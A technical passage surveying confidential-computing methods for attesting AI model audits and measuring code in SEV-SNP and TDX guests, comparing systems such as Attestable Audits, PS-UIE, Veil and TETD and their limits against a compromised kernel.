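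Two projects test models inside protected hardware, so that the results can be public while the weights stay secret. The earlier one, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), loads an encrypted model and encrypted test questions into an isolated environment. The environment runs the test and issues a signed statement containing the score and the digests of the model, the test code and the questions. When the model later goes into service, a second environment compares the model's digest with the one in the statement and stops if they differ.

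Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to four bits per parameter, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, and compared the results with an uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU:

| Measure | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
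| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expect that GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but the gap in MMLU scores shows that the two may not behave alike, so a client should ask which version the company tested.

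Imamura's Attestable Audit, presented in October 2026, applies the idea to any secret file. For software, it uses two certificates, each backed by a hardware report:

`build certificate = (source digest, build settings digest, program measurement)`

`audit certificate = (source digest, build settings digest, extra input digest, audit settings, verdict)`

The verifier checks that both contain the same source and build settings, and that the program measurement matches the one from the running machine. It can then link the verdict to that program without access to the code.

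Weights need no build certificate because the auditor tests them in the form the company will use. An auditing program in a confidential VM with a GPU would hash the weights, run a benchmark (for example, on resistance to instructions hidden in a document) and certify the score together with the digest. An open-source server in another confidential VM would hash the weights it loaded and include that digest in its evidence. The client would trust the server's digest because it could inspect the server's code, and would check that the audit certificate contains the same digest.

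Imamura has only sketched this use. The prototype audits a Python script inside Intel SGX, using a syntax check and the security scanner Bandit, and produces a hardware report that covers the verdict and the script's digest. Imamura gives no timings, and the prototype doesn't include the deployed service. Schnabl and colleagues provide better evidence that the approach can handle a real model, although users of their system have to trust Amazon, whose hypervisor isolates the enclaves.

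Imamura's design assumes that the developer may cheat, so the client must be able to inspect the auditing program and calculate its measurement. It also assumes that nobody has broken the hardware. Researchers have used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from current processors, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the audit. The certificates have no nonce because clients reuse them. If the processor's maker revokes the firmware version behind a certificate, the developer has to run the audit again.

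A developer can also run many audits and publish only the good results. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that clients specify in advance which audit they require. Clients should also check what the auditor hashed. If the auditor hashed only the weights, the developer could add an untested adapter or a different chat template and present the same certificate. The audit and the running service should therefore both use the digest of the complete manifest.

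## Can the guest be measured if its own kernel is compromised?

The digest of a model file reaches the evidence through software in the guest, and that software depends on the guest's kernel. IMA is part of the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can stop IMA from recording new programs, or make it record the digest of an approved program when a different program starts.

A vTPM at VMPL0 protects entries recorded before the kernel was compromised, but it accepts any digest the kernel sends, so a verifier can't rely on later ones. Suppose the document-summarising VM has recorded 600 files when an intruder takes over its kernel. The intruder could keep the list at 600 entries for a month or add entries of their choice, and the list would replay correctly in both cases.

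The verifier usually doesn't know when the break-in happened. If the intruder needed to run a program first, IMA may have recorded that program before it started, but an attack that arrives in a network packet leaves no file for IMA to hash.

Such break-ins are a realistic concern. Ahmad, Ou and colleagues (2023) point out that Linux has more than 31 million lines of code and that hundreds of vulnerabilities are discovered in it each year. Schwarz and Rossow (2024) add in *00SEVen* that attackers can still get into a confidential VM through a faulty network service or a tampered software package.

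### What code at VMPL0 can and cannot see

Several research groups have therefore moved measurement into a monitor, a small program that runs at VMPL0 on SEV-SNP while the guest's kernel runs at a less privileged level. The launch digest covers the monitor, which can read all of the guest's memory.

The monitor can also restrict the kernel. The kernel's page tables control how software may use each page of memory, but on SEV-SNP the processor also checks a second table, which has separate permissions for each privilege level. According to *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), these permissions cover reading, writing, execution by ordinary programs and execution by the kernel. An access succeeds only if both tables allow it. If the monitor removes write permission from a page in the second table, the kernel can't restore it by editing its own page tables.

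All of this requires a layer more privileged than the kernel. *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026) describes a simpler setup, the enlightened guest, in which the operating system runs at VMPL0. An intruder who compromises that kernel gets the highest privileges in the VM.

The monitor's weakness is that it doesn't detect events as they happen. Linux starts programs and loads libraries at its own privilege level, and the monitor runs only when called. Either the kernel must report each event, or the monitor must set page permissions so that the kernel can't proceed without the monitor.

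### Kernel modules

A kernel module is code, such as a device driver, that Linux loads into its running kernel. Modules have the kernel's full privileges, so an attacker can take over the kernel by loading a malicious one.

*VMPL-KMI* (Mei, Wang and Lin, 2025) uses a monitor in the SVSM to measure each kernel module as it loads. The monitor then uses privilege-level permissions to protect the module's code and read-only data, so an intruder who later gains control of Linux cannot rewrite them in memory. The system doesn't cover ordinary programs.

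Ahmad and colleagues had built a similar service as part of a system called Veil. Linux only allocates the memory for a module. The service checks the module's signature, copies the module in, connects it to the rest of the kernel and makes its code unwritable. If the service only checked the signature and then let Linux load the module, an intruder with administrator rights could alter the module after the check.

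Veil also protects the kernel's existing code. It removes write permission from every page of kernel code and kernel-mode execute permission from every page of kernel data. The researchers tested this by changing the kernel's page tables to make a module's code writable and then trying to overwrite it. The processor blocked the write and the VM halted.

Loading a small module took 5.7% longer with Veil, and unloading it took 4.2% longer. Starting the VM took about two seconds longer, or 13%. However, the prototype reused some of Linux's module-loading code and did not yet include the cryptography for measurement and communication. The tests support the claims about speed and memory protection, but they don't demonstrate a complete chain of evidence for a remote verifier.

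### PS-UIE: measuring ordinary programs from VMPL0

Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, extend the idea to programs and shared libraries. The processor runs instructions only from memory pages marked as executable, so they chose to check code at the moment Linux is about to grant that permission. They cover three ways for a program to get it:

| Linux call | Typical use |
|---|---|
| `execve` | Start a new program, along with the loader that prepares its libraries |
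| `mmap` with execute permission | Load a shared library |
| `mprotect` | Make memory executable that the program first mapped as data |

The last row covers a gap in IMA, which adds no entry at that step under a policy that only measures.

The system has a part in the Linux kernel, which intercepts the calls, and a monitor in COCONUT-SVSM, which makes the decisions. If the text converter loads a library, they work like this:

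1. The converter asks Linux to map the library as executable.
2. A hook in the kernel intercepts the request and notes the type of event, the file's role and identity, and the memory range to measure.
3. The kernel passes these details to the monitor. As with any call to the SVSM, the hypervisor switches the virtual processor to VMPL0.
4. The monitor reads the library's executable parts from guest memory and hashes them.
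5. The monitor looks for a policy rule that matches the event, the role and the digest.
6. The monitor writes a log record and extends a register of the SVSM's vTPM.
7. Linux grants or refuses execute permission according to the monitor's answer.

The monitor can also run in a mode that records events without blocking any.

The digest covers only the executable parts of a file, so it differs from IMA's hash of the whole file, and a verifier needs separate reference values. The system does not measure scripts, because an interpreter reads them as data.

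PS-UIE also refuses to let a program make anonymous memory executable, which rules out most JIT compilers. Mao and Chang describe this rule for memory that starts as data and becomes executable later, but they don't say what happens if a program requests anonymous memory that is executable from the start.

### The policy and the log

Each policy rule has the form

`(event, role, digest, allow or deny)`

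and a default action applies when no rule matches. An authority outside the VM signs the policy and gives it an epoch, a number that lets the monitor reject an older policy. Linux carries the policy to the monitor, but it can't forge the signature or bring back an old version that allowed a faulty converter.

The first policy arrives after the VM has already started some programs. Until then, the monitor measures without enforcing. The authority checks those early measurements and signs a policy, which can include the vTPM register value it expects. If the register holds a different value when the policy arrives, the monitor rejects the policy. An administrator would have to keep the VM from starting another program in the meantime, since that would change the register.

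For each event, the monitor computes

`record = H(event details || object details || result)`

`vPCR[16]_new = H(vPCR[16]_old || record)`

where vPCR[16] is PCR 16 of the vTPM. A verifier requests the log, information about the policy, and a quote covering the register. Besides replaying the log and comparing its digests with reference values, it checks each decision against the policy.

The monitor logs events, so it would add a new record if somebody restored the old version of the converter and ran it again, whereas IMA normally would not.

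On a standard TPM, PCR 16 is meant for debugging, and software can reset it to zero while the machine is running. The vTPM in this design therefore has to block resets and outside extensions of PCR 16, or a compromised kernel could replace the record. Mao and Chang do not describe this restriction.

### What the checks cost

Mao and Chang tested the prototype on a server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763. The table compares the time for each operation with the same guest when PS-UIE was off:

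| Operation | Measure only | Measure and enforce | Enforce with early refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a 4 KB program | 1.08× | 1.11× | 1.08× |
| Start a 1 MB program | 8.50× | 9.19× | 8.49× |
| Load one shared library | – | 1.71–3.29× | 1.22–1.98× |
| Load 16 shared libraries | – | 2.54–2.60× | 1.30–1.33× |

The ranges for libraries cover sizes from 4 KB to 1 MB.

With PS-UIE, the time needed to start a program has a fixed part and a part that grows with the program's size. The fixed part includes switching to VMPL0 and back. In Veil, on another EPYC processor, a switch between the operating system and the monitor took 7,135 cycles on average. The growing part is mainly hashing, since the monitor has to hash all of the executable code before the program starts. Linux normally reads a program's pages only as they are needed, so without PS-UIE a large program may start almost as quickly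 as a small one.

If the normal starting time were the same for both sizes, the enforcement results would fit

`slowdown = 1.08 + 0.0079 × size in KB`

By this estimate, a program with 100 KB of code would take 1.9 times as long to start, and one with 5 MB about 42 times as long. The estimate is rough because it rests on two measurements and real programs also do other work while starting. Still, a single average would mislead because the slowdown grows with code size.

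These figures apply to starting programs and loading code, not to running them. The delay would barely affect a model server that starts once and runs for a month, but it would repeatedly slow a build system that launches thousands of compilers an hour, especially because PS-UIE, unlike IMA, keeps no record of files it has already measured.

For early refusal, the monitor gives Linux a Bloom filter, a compact summary of the approved entries. The filter can prove that an item is not on the list, but it can't prove that an item is, so Linux may use it to refuse a request without calling the monitor, but never to grant one. The large savings for libraries in the last column therefore come from refusing code sooner, and an approved library still needs the full check.

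### What if the kernel does not ask?

Mao and Chang criticise IMA because its results can't be trusted once the guest's operating system is compromised. Yet their own security analysis assumes that the kernel's hooks "faithfully issue requests to VMPL0". The hooks are ordinary kernel code, and Linux also applies the monitor's decision. An intruder who controlled the kernel could interfere at several points:

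| What the compromised kernel does | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Grants execute permission without a request | Nothing |
| Describes an approved program's memory but runs another program | The approved program |
| Runs a program after the monitor refuses it | A refusal |
| Changes a program's pages after the monitor hashes them | The original contents |

In each case the log would match the quoted register. PS-UIE therefore does not solve the problem of measuring a guest whose kernel is already compromised. It protects the policy, the hashing and the old records from the kernel, but it still relies on the kernel to report what is about to run.

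The separation is more useful against an intruder who has administrator rights but hasn't yet taken over the kernel. Such an intruder couldn't install an older policy or edit the log. Since administrators can normally load kernel modules, the VM would also need protection like VMPL-KMI's to keep the intruder out of the kernel.

Veil's protection of kernel code would make the hooks harder to remove, because an intruder couldn't overwrite their instructions. An intruder might still avoid the hooks by changing the kernel's data, which remains writable and includes the page tables that give programs execute permission, or by misusing instructions already in the kernel.

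A stronger design would apply the second set of permissions to ordinary programs too. The monitor could withhold execute permission from every page until it had hashed the contents, and remove write permission at the same time. If the kernel skipped its measurement request, trying to run the program would cause a fault. Neither PS-UIE nor Veil does this. Linux constantly reuses memory pages for different purposes, so the monitor would have to change permissions often, and each change would need a switch to VMPL0.

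Veil's logging service depends on the kernel in the same way. A hook in Linux's audit system sends a record to protected memory before a critical event, and the kernel can't alter the record afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues trust the kernel to send correct records only until an attacker compromises it. They expect the earlier records will usually be enough to work out how the attacker got in.

### Looking at memory directly

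Schwarz and Rossow's system, 00SEVen, lets a VM's owner examine the guest remotely without relying on reports from its kernel. The owner connects over an encrypted channel to an agent at VMPL0. The agent can read memory and processor registers, pause the operating system so that nothing changes during the examination, and stop it when it uses a chosen page or kernel function.

If a compromised kernel started a program without reporting it, the program's code would still be in memory for the agent to find. Recognising it is harder because analysis tools often find running programs by following the kernel's own lists, which an intruder may have falsified. An examination also covers only one moment, so it can miss a program that has already finished.

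The agent also needs some cooperation from the host, which carries its network traffic and decides when each privilege level runs. Schwarz and Rossow assume that the intruder and the cloud provider don't work together. If they did, the host could delay an examination while the intruder removed the traces.

This kind of inspection is better suited to the VM's owner than to its clients. A client who could use the agent to read all of the summarising VM's memory could also read every other client's documents. To give clients evidence, the agent would have to run a fixed check and sign only the result.

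### Protecting one program from the kernel

NestedSGX, described in *The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), takes a narrower approach. It treats the guest's operating system as untrusted and protects a selected part of an application in an enclave, an area of memory that the operating system can't read or change. The system runs on AMD hardware but imitates the programming model of Intel's SGX, after which it is named.

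A monitor at VMPL0 loads the enclave, measures it and provides attestation evidence for a remote party. The operating system can run other code, but the monitor doesn't attest that code. A compromised kernel could prevent the enclave from running, but it couldn't load different code and have the monitor attest it as the approved enclave.

Moving between an enclave and the rest of the application took 32,000 to 34,000 processor cycles, about twice as long as on SGX. The average overhead was below 2% for programs that mainly use the processor and memory, and below 15.68% for those that do a lot of input and output. Veil also offers enclaves, which slowed five real programs by 4.9% to 63.9%. The two papers used different workloads and machines, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

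The company could put the key that signs its summaries in an enclave. Protecting the whole service would be harder. The enclave would rely on the untrusted kernel for files and network connections, so it would have to encrypt what it sent and check what came back. The GPU driver also runs in that kernel, where documents on their way to the model could be exposed.

### A different arrangement on TDX

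On Intel hardware, TD partitioning could put a monitor above the guest's kernel, much as VMPL0 does. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) chose another method in *TETD* because they regard the most privileged layer as a single point of failure that grows with every function developers add to it. For example, PS-UIE's monitor adds about 2,500 lines of code to the SVSM, and that code handles requests from a kernel that may be hostile.

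TETD puts a protected agent in the same TDX guest as the operating system and uses the host to keep them apart. The agent can work in two ways:

- **With the guest paused.** While the operating system runs, the host blocks access to the agent's memory. To run the agent, the host first stops all of the guest's other processors. This suits a memory examination.
- **Alongside the guest.** The host places the agent at a secret, random address. A wrong guess by the kernel causes a fault that the host can detect, and the host then moves the agent elsewhere. This suits tasks such as signing messages.

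For an agent of 2 MB in an address space of 2^51 bytes, the chance that a single guess hits the agent is about

`2^21 / 2^51 = 1 in 2^30`

or roughly one in a billion.

In the TETD paper's tests, an agent copied a guest's 2 GB of memory in 3.1 seconds after the guest's kernel had been deliberately crashed. In the paper's benchmarks, TETD slowed the guest by at most 6.8%, when the host paused the guest 100 times a second.

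The agent's protection from the guest's kernel depends on the host, which confidential VMs are designed to guard against. If the host helps an intruder in that kernel, the agent loses this protection, though TDX still prevents the host from reading the guest's memory. Wang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the provider therefore has little reason to misbehave. The argument is weaker for a customer who fears that somebody has already broken into the provider's systems.

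TDX's evidence doesn't identify the agent separately either. The kernel can extend an RTMR with the agent's digest during boot, but a later quote doesn't show whether the agent or the kernel requested it. The researchers therefore put an encrypted key in the signing agent's image and send the decryption key after the guest passes attestation, so that the agent can sign its own statements. The key's secrecy again depends on the host and the guest's kernel not cooperating.

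### When approved code misbehaves

A hash taken at load time describes a program as it was before it processed any input. Suppose the text converter has a bug in how it reads long tables, and a malicious client uploads a document that uses the bug to overwrite part of the converter's memory. The client might make the converter run its approved instructions in an unintended order, or only change the address it sends the text to.

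In this example, the converter loads no new code and makes no page executable, so IMA and PS-UIE have nothing to record. dm-verity would still find the correct blocks on the disk, and write-protecting the code wouldn't help because the code hasn't changed. Examining memory might reveal the altered data, if the examiner knew what the data should be.

Enclaves don't remove this weakness. NestedSGX excludes memory errors inside an enclave from its threat model, and TETD measures only the agent's image as the guest loaded it. A bug in a monitor at VMPL0 could do more damage, because an intruder who exploited it might also forge the earlier entries.

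Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent many of these bugs. Restarting the VM from its measured image would clear the altered converter from memory but would not fix the bug, so the same document could exploit it again.
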